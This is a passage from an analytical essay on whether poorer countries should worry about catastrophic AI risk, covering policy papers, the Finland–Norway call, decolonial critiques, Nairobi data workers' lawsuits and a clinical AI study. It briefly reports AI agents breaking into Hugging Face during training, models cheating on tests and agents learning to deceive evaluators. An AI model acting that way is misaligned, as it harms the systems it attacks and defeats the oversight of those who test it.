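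The comparison leaves out middle-income countries, which include India, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya and are home to most people in the Global South. It also counts teams without regard to their size or skill. In rich countries, banks, universities and telephone companies often run their own teams. If the total includes those, the gap between national governments is smaller than the gap between the totals, though still large. Six teams can cover 25 countries only if some countries share a team, and a three-day intrusion leaves little time to ask a neighbour for help.

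The developer of the agents that attacked Hugging Face missed the attack, and Hugging Face caught it because it was a technology company with capable security staff. A tax office or hospital network without such staff might have learned of the intrusion much later. Rich countries are not well prepared either. In April and June 2025, IST ran exercises simulating a loss of control at a frontier laboratory and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current models can do.

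Poor countries are less able to respond to harm from AI, whether or not they build it, because responding takes money, skilled people and working institutions. Finland and Estonia build no frontier models but would respond to a cyberattack better than most countries. Building AI helps mainly because countries that build it tend to have these resources, and because a government can summon a company based in its capital.

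### The charge of parochialism

Critics sometimes dismiss the fear of AI catastrophe as the preoccupation of a few rich places. The usual reply is that concern arose where the systems are built because people there know the most about them. Engineers at a frontier company, for example, see a model cheat on a test months before anyone else does. Similarly, the ozone hole mattered to Chileans even though British scientists in Antarctica discovered it.

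Norway is an example of how such knowledge can reach a country that builds no frontier models. In early September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, publicly warned about the speed of development. A week later, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was calling his counterparts abroad. He told reporters that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

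The reply is only partly accurate as history, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom founded their institutes before there were any frontier systems to observe, and their early concern came from philosophy. It fits much better after about 2023, when people who had watched the models misbehave began to issue warnings.

It also covers only one kind of knowledge. Someone at Anthropic may know how an agent learns to deceive its evaluators, but is unlikely to know how a disputed election in Kenya turns violent, or which ministry in Kampala would buy a surveillance system. Judging how a powerful technology would affect a country also requires knowledge of that country, which several African researchers have tried to supply.

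### What poorer countries stand to lose

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) expect that within five to ten years the leading AI systems will do a wide range of economically valuable work better than people, with little supervision. They then examine how such systems would interact with weaknesses that many countries in the Global South already have, and identify six dangers: a harsher economy, more destructive wars, longer-lasting dictatorships, mass manipulation, the deeper subordination of local cultures, and a catastrophe that could extend to human extinction.

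The economic danger arises because many poor countries have tried to grow by selling cheap labour. If AI can run a call centre or write routine software, a company in Chicago has less reason to pay for either in Manila or Bangalore. Robots could later reduce demand for these countries' factory work too. The lost income would leave these countries even more dependent on richer ones.

The authors argue that a lack of skills and computers would not keep armed groups in poor countries from using advanced AI in war, because foreign powers already supply weapons in such conflicts. They cite accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates supplied drones and arms to the warring sides in Sudan. They add that smuggling and falling prices would also spread the technology. The argument seems right for drones and other finished weapons, but it is less convincing for systems that run on remote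 servers, because a supplier can switch them off.

The argument about dictatorship has the clearest mechanism. Autocrats depend on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd or turn on the ruler. An obedient AI system would remove that check. Countries with weak courts and underfunded civic groups have few other checks, and many have been under one-party or military rule within living memory. The argument about manipulation is the weakest of the six. It relies on surveys in which people in countries such as Brazil and India say they trust AI, and on lower levels of schooling, but neither shows that AI would deceive people there more easily.

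Of the six dangers, only extinction would affect every country equally. The other five would hit poorer countries harder, which is the main support for the words "at least as much" in the general argument. This also changes the argument, because a risk that is worse for some countries is not shared in any simple sense, and two governments that both fear "catastrophic AI" may want quite different protection from it. For example, Nigeria might care most about arms supplies or lost jobs, and Norway about runaway agents.

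All six depend on forecasts. The paper takes most of these from researchers in rich countries and adds its own regional evidence. A stall in AI progress after 2024 would have weakened the paper's case, but progress has continued, and the forecast of systems that carry out long tasks by themselves looks sounder now than it did in 2024.

### What levers they hold

An earlier paper, *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023), addresses the problem that a country may care about catastrophic AI risk but be unable to influence it. It found that nearly all research on governing this risk concerned the United States, China and Europe. The field's biggest funder, which was recruiting policy staff at the time, preferred specialists in the US, the EU, Britain and China. The paper treats the risk as plausible and argues that countries such as India, Singapore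 and Brazil could influence it more than was generally assumed. Almost every means of influence it describes depends on a condition, and three years later it is possible to check whether those conditions have held.

A country with its own supercomputers could decide who trains AI models on them, and which models. India had built 18 by 2023, four of which were on the list of the world's 500 most powerful. But these machines, built for weather forecasting and physics, have a small fraction of the computing power a frontier developer now uses. No leading developer needs to borrow one, so rules on their use would currently restrict local universities and start-ups. This could change if India builds on a much larger scale, but most other countries in the Global South cannot influence AI development this way.

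Data centres are more promising, because a state has legal authority over hardware on its own soil. It could require a cloud company to report very large training runs or check who its customers are. But companies choose where to build, and a government that has spent years attracting a data centre will hesitate to antagonise its owner. This approach could work for the Gulf states and Singapore, which have money and sites that companies want, or for a group of neighbours that adopt the same rule. It can do little for the many countries that host no AI chips.

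Abungu and colleagues counted Singapore as part of the Global South in 2023, but the CIGI paper leaves it out. This makes the two awkward to read together, because the places with the best means of influence are mostly not the ones with the most serious weaknesses.

Openly released models make more countries relevant to catastrophic AI risk, because a small team anywhere can adapt one, possibly into something dangerous. A government can license or prosecute developers on its own territory, but it can't recall a model that people have already copied or stop a team in another country. Each country therefore matters as a possible weak link, which gives others a reason to help it regulate but gives it little power over the companies that release the models.

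The paper also points to the workers who grade a model's answers so that the developer can train it to give answers people prefer, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers have bought much of this labour in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines. A government could in principle set conditions on the work, including safety conditions, but companies can move it to another country within weeks, and they increasingly use AI to do the grading. A rule on pay and working hours might well help the workers, but governments had little power to limit dangerous AI this way in 2023, and they have less now.

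Developing countries' remaining source of influence is diplomacy, because they hold a large majority in the UN General Assembly. The paper gives two cases in which their framing of an issue changed the rules. They argued that a low-carbon transition would hinder growth, and this argument affected climate agreements. They also argued that public health matters more than patents. In 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization agreed in Doha that patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health, although the companies that owned the patents were mostly in rich countries.

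The Doha campaign over medicines was backed by factories in India that could make the drugs anyway. The case looks encouraging for AI because the owners of frontier models are in rich countries too, but nobody in the Global South can yet copy a frontier model in that way. A majority at the UN can therefore create institutions and embarrass companies, but it cannot compel the American or Chinese ones. It can also oppose limits on AI. One concern raised in 2023 was that developing countries might decide that highly capable AI was essential to their development and resist limits on it. Nigeria's statement to the Assembly in September 2026 was close to that position.

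Diplomacy is therefore the only way most of these countries can reduce the risk, and it works slowly. A handful of states control the technical measures, and each measure works better when several governments use it together.

### An African agenda

In their white paper, Segun and colleagues accept that the risks of frontier models are universal, but add that their distribution and impact will be unequal. They soon turn to harms that are specific to Africa. Police in Uganda said that facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists there and in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, feared that the government would use the cameras against its opponents. Segun and colleagues see Huawei's plans to invest $430 million in African data centres as part of what they liken to a digital land grab by Chinese and American companies.

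The evidence is uneven. OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments aimed at Ghana's presidential election, so that case is well supported, whatever effect the comments had. The source cited for the claim that AI-altered audio stirred up ethnic tension in Kenya's 2022 election is a BBC article about false claims over academic qualifications. The examples from the Ebola outbreaks and the Covid-19 pandemic show how much damage rumours can do where people distrust the authorities, but most of those rumours needed no AI. These cases are better evidence of a weakness that AI could be used to exploit than of harm that AI has done.

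Few African governments are working on AI safety. Of the states with available measurements, 26.8% showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The paper proposes five steps.

| Proposal | What it could improve | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Policy centred on the human rights of the most vulnerable | Limits on surveillance, protection for workers | It relies on governments that sometimes do the surveillance |
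| An African AI Safety Institute | Local testing, advice to ministries, a seat among foreign institutes | Funding, specialists, and access to unreleased models |
| Public AI literacy | Resistance to fraud and deepfakes | Slow, and little use against failures inside a laboratory |
| An early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages | Detection of faults that English tests miss | Developers have to run the tests and act on them |
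| A yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security | A common position in negotiations | Members disagree, and a forum cannot bind them |

The language tests look like the best value. They cost little compared with a data centre, a team can run them on any publicly available model, and they would catch failures such as the hypothetical one about painkillers in Swahili. An institute could do more, though much of that depends on access. It could study released models without permission, but it would need the developer's consent to examine a model before release. Companies have so far given that consent mainly to governments with leverage over them. A single institute for the continent would have a better chance of getting it than a dozen national ones.

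The five steps address the weak capacity to respond on which the whole argument depends. They would help African countries notice trouble sooner and make those countries harder to harm, but none would stop an AI agent from escaping in California.

Abungu is an author of all three papers, and Sumaya Nur Adan is an author of two. The papers are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence about what African researchers think, though the overlap doesn't weaken their arguments.

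### The Finland–Norway call

The call that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026 is the closest diplomatic equivalent of this argument. It describes serious risks, then warnings by scientists and executives, then the need for help in every region. It then makes three demands, each addressed to a different group.

Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. A company cannot make testing mandatory for itself, so this depends on the governments that regulate it. A safety protocol would also have to cover how a company contains its models while it tests them, which the text does not mention. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in training and evaluation, so a test before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

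The text recommends that governments and regional organisations coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. This is the valuable part for most of the Global South. With shared reports, other platforms would have learned about the July attack sooner, and access to evaluators would help a ministry that cannot test a model itself. But the text includes no funding or deadline, and without funding, "access to expertise" could be limited to a few places at a conference.

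Finally, the signatories said UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore a new international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The word "explore" does not commit anyone to act, and the signatories did not say what the thresholds are or who would measure them. They added, in the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. This addresses the fear that safety rules will become a form of gatekeeping, but does not explain how to avoid it.

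The call carried the names of 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

| Region | Countries at launch |
|---|---|
| Europe (11) | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
| Africa (2) | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia and the Middle East (5) | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates |
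| Elsewhere (2) | Australia, Canada |

At least 15 of the 20 signatories are high-income countries, and none is low-income. No country from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia was among them. So the first signatories did not include the countries least able to respond to an AI incident, which by this argument should care at least as much as anyone. Their absence is weak evidence of indifference, because small foreign ministries often sign late and some may never have received a draft. Kenya and South Africa did sign, which shows that the concern is not confined to rich countries.

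The list of signatories grew quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after the launch. On 20 November, Gill told reporters ahead of the Bridgetown summit that the total had reached 32 states and the Commission, but he did not name the additions. Finland's published text still lists the launch signatories. Without a full list, nobody outside the process can tell whether the 12 newcomers made the group more or less European. The United States and China, which have legal authority over nearly all the companies covered by the first demand, were not among the original 20.

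## The view that fear of future catastrophe hides harms already under way

Eleven weeks before Finland and Norway launched their call, two coalitions of campaign groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, sent the UN a very different account of what is wrong with AI. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they wrote that a handful of American and Chinese companies dominate AI while poorer countries supply the labour, minerals, land and water. They concluded that this order "lacks legitimacy" and did not mention loss of control.

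Critics make three claims. The first is that governments and researchers worry about the wrong risks, because imagined disasters get attention that police cameras, biased software and badly paid data work do not. The second is that the wrong people choose which risks to prioritise, since most of them live in a few rich countries. The third is that this choice suits the companies that build AI, which would rather discuss future machines than the lawsuits they face now. People often treat these claims as one, but any of them could be true without the others. For example, a committee of Kenyan and Bolivian scientists might still rank loss of control first, and a warning could be correct even if a company profits from it.

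### From decolonial theory to the UN

Much of this view's vocabulary comes from *Decolonial AI* by Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), who borrowed the idea of coloniality, meaning the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They saw it in AI where automated decisions deepen old discrimination, where companies exploit weak labour and privacy laws, and where a few countries write rules that the rest have to accept.

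Mohamed and colleagues criticised AI safety in only a few lines. They wrote that the Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 meeting held by the Future of Life Institute in California, concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of human-level AI. They called both issues critical, but objected that the drafters had overlooked how military risks reach conflict zones in poor countries first and had not considered whose values the principles represented. Their description is slightly unfair, since the principles also covered privacy and the sharing of AI's economic benefits. But they objected to what the drafters left out, and did not call the fear of advanced AI foolish.

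Mohamed and colleagues offer better evidence on who decides than on who gets hurt. At the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on data flows because they felt it did not reflect their priorities. The main example of harm is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. They say it tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, where data protection was weak, intending to use them later in America and Britain. The dates fit Nigeria but not Kenya, which voted nine months after Donald Trump's election. Even so, they had good reason to ask why the firm became an international scandal only after it had worked on voters in rich countries.

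Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, argues that technology companies gain control similar to what colonial governments took by force. They do this by owning the infrastructure and deciding which problems their software should solve. In 2016, for example, Facebook announced that it was mapping the population of most of Africa from satellite images, and presented this partly as humanitarian aid. Imported methods may also not work. Birhane cites research on breast cancer in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, reach care later and have fewer treatments available. Mammogram screening does little to reduce deaths there, and examination by hand serves women better. She says she is not rejecting AI, and she praises a Kenyan team's model for spotting disease in cassava plants.

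Birhane accuses technology enthusiasts, not people who fear technology, of hiding present harms. She writes that at a large conference in Tangier in 2019, excitement about the latest tools drowned out the few people who wanted to discuss harm. This is a problem for the view that fear of future catastrophe hides such harms, because African ministries have probably heard far more sales talk than warnings about superintelligence. Some of her examples also have little to do with AI. Kenya's biometric identity scheme threatened to exclude minorities who lacked birth certificates, but an ordinary fingerprint database would have posed the same threat.

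By 2025 some critics were trying to change AI safety from within the field. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025) introduced a set of Brookings essays on what safety means to the "Global Majority", a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Okolo accused the field of "often privileging abstract future scenarios over pressing sociotechnical harms" and criticised how the AI safety summits chose participants. Her remedies include fieldwork on how AI performs where infrastructure is poor, tests based on exams such as the West African school certificate, and support for local researchers, all of which could go ahead alongside research on catastrophe.

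The six contributors' aims differed. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, writing on Oceania, rejected the field's assumptions as colonial and proposed replacing them with environmental justice and digital sovereignty. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon wanted South-East Asia to play a bigger part in existing safety work. Grace Chege came from ILINA, the Nairobi programme on highly capable AI, so at least one contributor belonged to both camps.

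In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a submission to the UN in May 2026, the Global Digital Justice Forum called for tougher rules on AI. It complained that a "pro-industry approach" dominates debates on safety and that these have no link to binding standards. It asked for mandatory risk assessments before companies deploy high-risk systems, audits afterwards, and a precautionary approach, which generally means acting on a serious threat before anyone has proved it. As evidence that harms are growing, it cited the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs.

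These demands come close to those of people who fear catastrophe. The leaders who signed the Finland–Norway call also wanted mandatory testing before release. The Global South Alliance asked for agreed red lines, according to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*, and so did the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. An engineer worried about rogue agents and a campaigner worried about facial recognition could support much of the same law, but they would disagree about what to test for, and the campaigner would want some products taken off the market. The July statement, published in full as CIPESA's *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), calls for a global moratorium on remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons.

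Ashby, in *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, argues that governments can and should deal with both kinds of risk. Their remedies and causes overlap, which supports her argument. For example, a company that rushes a release or escapes liability is more likely to cause either kind of harm. But she does not explain how a ministry with a single AI official should divide that person's time between them. Shared remedies also do not show that people give both problems enough attention, a question researchers have begun to test by experiment.

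### Who gains, and who speaks for whom

Fear of catastrophe could plausibly serve AI companies, as critics charge. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. Expensive licensing rules can keep out smaller rivals, and a debate about rogue models can draw attention away from a developer's own negligence. Tucker and colleagues thought this had happened in the UN Scientific Panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in.

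However, people first raised the fear of catastrophe before there were any frontier companies to benefit from it, and some of the remedies would hurt those companies badly. Whether the companies gain seems to depend mostly on the remedy. Voluntary promises suit them well, mandatory testing with outside evaluators suits them less, and a halt to training would hurt the leaders most. The Forum's complaint is about voluntary promises, and many people who fear catastrophe would agree with it on that point.

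Critics who object that the AI debate is run from rich countries often live in those countries themselves. When they wrote *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and Png was at Oxford. Birhane was a doctoral student in Dublin, and Okolo's series came from a Washington think tank. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warned against "speaking for the oppressed" and against dividing the world into the West and the rest.

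Where writers come from or work settles very little in this debate. Mohamed is South African and Birhane is Ethiopian, and both know things that Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, might not. But the same standard has to apply to everyone, so if working in Oxford disqualifies Bostrom, it also disqualifies Png. The two coalitions, though also unelected, have a somewhat better claim to speak for others because their members include organisations such as CIPESA, which works on digital policy in East and Southern Africa.

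### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Some critics go further and say that existential risks are already here. In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute in New York, Singh and Vale argue that people in the Global South face AI risks today "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those that Bostrom and others predict.

Singh and Vale rely on a distinction from disaster research. A hazard is an event or process that could do damage, exposure is how many people and things are in its path, and vulnerability is how badly it would harm them. For example, an earthquake in an empty desert harms nobody. Singh and Vale think writers on existential risk look only for a hazard large enough to kill everyone at once, such as an asteroid or a superintelligence. In their view, a smaller hazard, or several slow ones together, could threaten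 the existence of a heavily exposed and poorly protected society.

Their economic example is call-centre work. They cite a 2021 news report that chatbot use in call centres had risen from under 10% before the pandemic to almost 25%, and warn of lost incomes in places like the Philippines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI eliminates half of the world's call-centre jobs within three years.

| | City in a poor country | City in a rich country |
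|---|---|---|
| Hazard: share of call-centre jobs lost | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Exposure: households living on a call-centre wage | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Vulnerability: affected households that can no longer afford food | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 |
| Households that go hungry | 1 in 40 | 1 in 4,000 |

The same hazard does a hundred times as much damage in the poorer city, with exposure and vulnerability each accounting for a factor of ten.

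Splitting risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability shows where a government can act. Only the developers, or the states that regulate them, can slow the hazard. But the poorer city could reduce its exposure by attracting other employers, or its vulnerability by paying unemployment benefit, without needing the developers' agreement. For countries with no influence over frontier companies, that is a more practical programme than most. The method also covers the standard fear of an AI system that kills everyone, a hazard to which every person would be fully exposed and fully vulnerable.

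The word "existential" is harder to justify. One household in 40 going hungry is a disaster, but the city would survive and could recover. Singh and Vale move between the survival of a family, a population and humanity without saying whose existence is at stake. The word would be accurate for a society of a few hundred people that might cease to exist because a mine supplying the chip industry had poisoned its only river, but the essay has no such case.

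Singh and Vale's military example is even weaker. They group American and Israeli drones, which have mostly had human operators, with autonomous weapons. They also cite UN experts who reported that weapons able to find their own targets had been used in Libya. The system the experts named was Turkish, and the war was between Libyan factions, so it poorly illustrates the North testing weapons on the South. The environmental example, about mining and electronic waste, shows that weak regulators make the damage worse, but not that the damage is comparable to extinction.

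Singh and Vale draw a better argument from Bostrom's own writing. One of his categories of existential risk is "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that is dismal and irreparable. They suggest that this should include escaping a rogue superintelligence in a way that leads to ecological collapse and mass misery in the South. That would count if the misery were permanent, as Bostrom's definition requires, but poverty that a later government could relieve would not.

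They also say that Bostrom fears only losing the chance to keep accumulating capital, for example by colonising other planets. That leaves out the people who would die, most of whom would live in the Global South, as most people do. Someone who gives no weight to future generations would still have reason to prevent an extinction.

The wider definition makes clearer why the same technology hurts some countries more than others, but it also extends the word "existential" to a set of grave harms. This makes the word less useful, because a minister who hears it applied to both lost jobs and human extinction can't tell from it which is larger or more likely.

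### The data workers of Nairobi

Among present harms, the work of labelling data for AI is unusually well documented. A year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, its language models often produced racist and violent text because they had learned from the open internet. To build a filter for such text, OpenAI needed labelled examples. Dozens of workers in Nairobi employed by Sama, an American outsourcing company, spent months reading and classifying hate speech and descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for this purpose, according to TIME.

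BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023), a summary of TIME's investigation, reports that the lowest-paid workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. Computer Weekly puts the top of the range at $2, and explains that outsourcing firms chose Nairobi for its high unemployment, educated young people and many English speakers. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, had defended its pay by arguing that much higher wages would "distort local labor markets". That is a serious argument about wages, but it doesn't address whether people who read about child abuse all day should have proper psychological care.

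The filter was itself a safety measure. Workers in Nairobi read the worst material so that users elsewhere would not have to. Testing the finished chatbot would not reveal how this work harmed them.

Most of the litigation comes from a different group of Sama workers, who reviewed violent and hateful posts for Facebook. In 2022 one of them, Daniel Motaung, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. His lawyers alleged that misleading job advertisements had drawn people into the work from Kenya and other African countries, and that this amounted to forced labour and human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

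In January 2023 Sama announced the closure of its moderation centre and dismissed its moderators. Conflict of Laws reports that 183 of them sued two months later, arguing that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging unfair termination* reports that they also accused the companies of punishing them for organising. That May, more than 150 people who worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union. In 2024 a lawsuit alleged severe post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety among 140 former moderators.

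Meta replied that Kenyan courts could not try it because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. TechCabal's *Meta’s ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* (2024) reports that Meta lost that argument in the employment court in 2023 and in the Court of Appeal in September 2024, by which time settlement talks had failed and the moderators were seeking $1.6 billion. The employment court was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings to an unspecified date, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). Nobody appears to have reported a ruling since.

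Sama had stopped moderating content for Meta but still labelled AI data for it. In April 2026 Meta ended a large contract with Sama's Nairobi office, and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs, according to an agency story carried by WHIO. Some workers had recently told reporters that their labelling included footage from Meta's smart glasses of people using the toilet or having sex. A Kenyan workers' organisation said Meta cut the contract because the workers had spoken out, an accusation Meta had not directly addressed, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired*. The footage quickly led to privacy inquiries in Britain and Kenya and a class action in the United States. By then, the moderators had waited four years for a trial. Mohamed and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in the Cambridge Analytica case, where the harm drew a faster response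 once it affected people in rich countries.

In November, Sama told its creditors that it was liquidating and blamed the lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Any award against Sama will now be hard to collect, so the workers' chances of compensation depend largely on whether the courts hold Meta responsible for people it never formally employed. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan campaign group, responded by demanding compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

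The closure also partly supports Sama's defenders, because more than a thousand people lost jobs that many of them presumably preferred to the alternatives, and other companies may now avoid Nairobi. The Kenyan government seems to share that worry. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that the government's desire for outsourcing jobs has in effect put it on Meta's side. According to *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* (Nderi, 2025), tech workers have challenged a business bill in the High Court, alleging that technology companies lobbied for it in response to the moderators' lawsuits.

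This is strong evidence that AI companies can shift harms onto people who have little say, but poor evidence that fear of catastrophe hides those harms. The obstacles in Nairobi were a chain of contractors, slow courts and a government that wanted the jobs, and all of them would have existed even if nobody had written about superintelligence.

### A principle borrowed from climate law

The Global Digital Justice Forum wants governments to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a basic norm for AI. The principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Climate change affects everyone, so every state has a duty to act, but states that emitted more in the past and can afford more have to do more. In December 2025 the G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, regretted that a UN declaration on digital policy had left the principle out. The Forum took up the complaint at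 a session in Geneva the following July, which it describes in *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities* (2026).

On AI, the two coalitions use the July statement to call for global commitments to fund locally led infrastructure and models in the South. They justify this by arguing that trade, tax and patent rules now move wealth from South to North. They also want a "CERN for AI", a public network of research centres named after the European physics laboratory, which would give researchers from developing countries access to computing power. The part that might have helped the workers in Nairobi is a separate demand for a binding treaty on multinational companies. The United States and China would presumably owe the most under any such funding scheme, but the statement contains no sums and no formula for dividing the cost.

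The analogy with carbon emissions has several weak points. Scientists can add up tonnes of carbon dioxide by country and by year, and a tonne from 1950 still warms the planet. AI harm has no such unit, and compute is only the nearest substitute. The same chips can run a cancer study or a surveillance system, and a training run from 2020 does not go on causing damage as old emissions do. The advantage of the countries that started early does build up over time, which may be a good reason for them to share, though a different one from having polluted.

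Exemptions would also be riskier for AI than for climate. Climate negotiators could give poor countries lighter duties at first because a small emitter adds little to the total. With a dangerous pathogen or an escaped AI agent, a single failure anywhere may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a country with lighter safety rules could attract careless developers. It would be much safer to vary who pays and keep the safety standards the same for everyone.

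China is a further difficulty because it has long claimed the status of a developing country in climate talks. The two coalitions name Chinese companies alongside American ones as the dominant powers in AI, so China would have to agree to join the states that pay. The United States has little reason to agree either, because developing countries have less to bargain with than they did over climate, where no agreement could work without limits on their own future emissions.

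The Forum admits that the principle "may just be an analogy" for now. The part based on ability to pay is the easiest to defend because it requires no agreement about blame. But climate policy shows that payment can still be slow. Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 and reached that figure two years late, even though they had a treaty, an agreed list of donors and a way of counting the money.

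## The view that the main risk is being left without AI

Many governments in the Global South disagree with the campaign groups that speak on its behalf. Their ministers have heard the warnings about rogue agents and the complaints about data work, but they still think the bigger danger is that their countries will get too little AI and get it too late.

Their argument is about opportunity cost, the value of what someone gives up by choosing one thing over another. If an AI tool would help patients, farmers or pupils, a government that waits for a safer one gives up that help in the meantime. The loss is easy to overlook, because no list of AI incidents includes someone who dies after a missed diagnosis in a clinic without AI. By this reasoning, a government should wait only if waiting prevents more harm than it causes. That is less likely in a poor country, where the alternative to a flawed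 AI system may be an exhausted nurse or no staff at all.

### What a year's delay would cost

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Some Penda clinicians got an assistant built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, that checked their notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. The other clinicians worked as before. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and outside doctors graded a sample of the records. Clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper estimates that, at Penda alone, the assistant would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

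If the Kenyan government had made Penda wait a year while officials wrote safety rules, patients would have had 22,000 more visits with a diagnostic error. If one error in 1,000 were fatal (an invented figure), 22 patients would have died because of the delay, and the rules would have to prevent more than 22 deaths to be worth it. That would be hard, because the outside doctors graded what clinicians actually did, so the error counts already include mistakes that the assistant led them into. The rules would have to prevent a harm the study could not detect, such as a leak of patients' records.

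If Kenya could cut by one in a million the chance of a global catastrophe that would kill all of its roughly 55 million people, it would save 55 lives on average, more than twice the number lost to the delay. But Kenya cannot lower that chance by keeping an assistant out of a clinic, because the danger comes mainly from new models that companies train in other countries. A country that only uses AI therefore bears the full harm of its own caution and gets almost no protection from catastrophe in return. This seems to be the best point in the argument, although it applies only to using AI. It is no reason to oppose tests on new frontier models, which would not have taken a 2024 model away from Penda.

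There is good evidence that the model reduced errors, but only weak evidence that it improved patients' health. About 4% of patients in each group later said they felt no better, and the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI, which sells the model, helped run the study. Penda's managers had to coach clinicians to act on the warnings, and the clinics already had electronic records, which many rural clinics lack.

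Results in education have a similar weakness. In a World Bank trial in Edo State, Nigeria, secondary-school pupils spent six weeks practising English after school with Microsoft's Copilot. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to pupils outside the programme, a large gain for so short a time. But the other pupils got no extra lessons, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the chatbot rather than the additional hours. On farming, *AI治理，全球南方国家需要的是什么* (2026), by two scholars at China Agricultural University, warns that systems trained mainly on data from large farms may fail to recognise smallholders' crops and soils, and so widen the gap between large farms and smallholders.

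Forecasts of AI's effect on whole economies vary widely. According to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story, the World Bank has said that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade, while the IMF expects it to add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the same period. If incomes normally grow by 2% a year, they rise about sevenfold in a century, and the same rise in ten years would require growth of about 22% a year. The IMF's forecast amounts to about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. Both forecasts depend on conditions, which for the World Bank include electricity, connectivity and skills.

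The World Bank also says the window is narrow. *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Bank advised low-income economies to seize a "golden opportunity". A finance minister would be wise to plan on a figure much closer to the IMF's, which is still worth having but gives less reason to hurry.

### What governments told the UN

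In September 2026, several governments expressed versions of this view at the UN General Assembly. The table draws on the statements that Jahangir and Hendrix collected.

| Government | Theme | What its speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Refusing to give up the technology out of fear | AI in healthcare, education, farming and government |
| DR Congo | A digital divide that turns into an "intelligence divide" | A capacity-building fund, and support for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
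| Bangladesh | The same divide | Technology transfer, training, affordable access |
| India | National control | A right for each country to develop its own models |
| South Africa | Rules written without Africa | A stake in the rules, and more processing of minerals in Africa |
| Argentina | Government control over innovation | No regulation in advance, limited liability, tax incentives |

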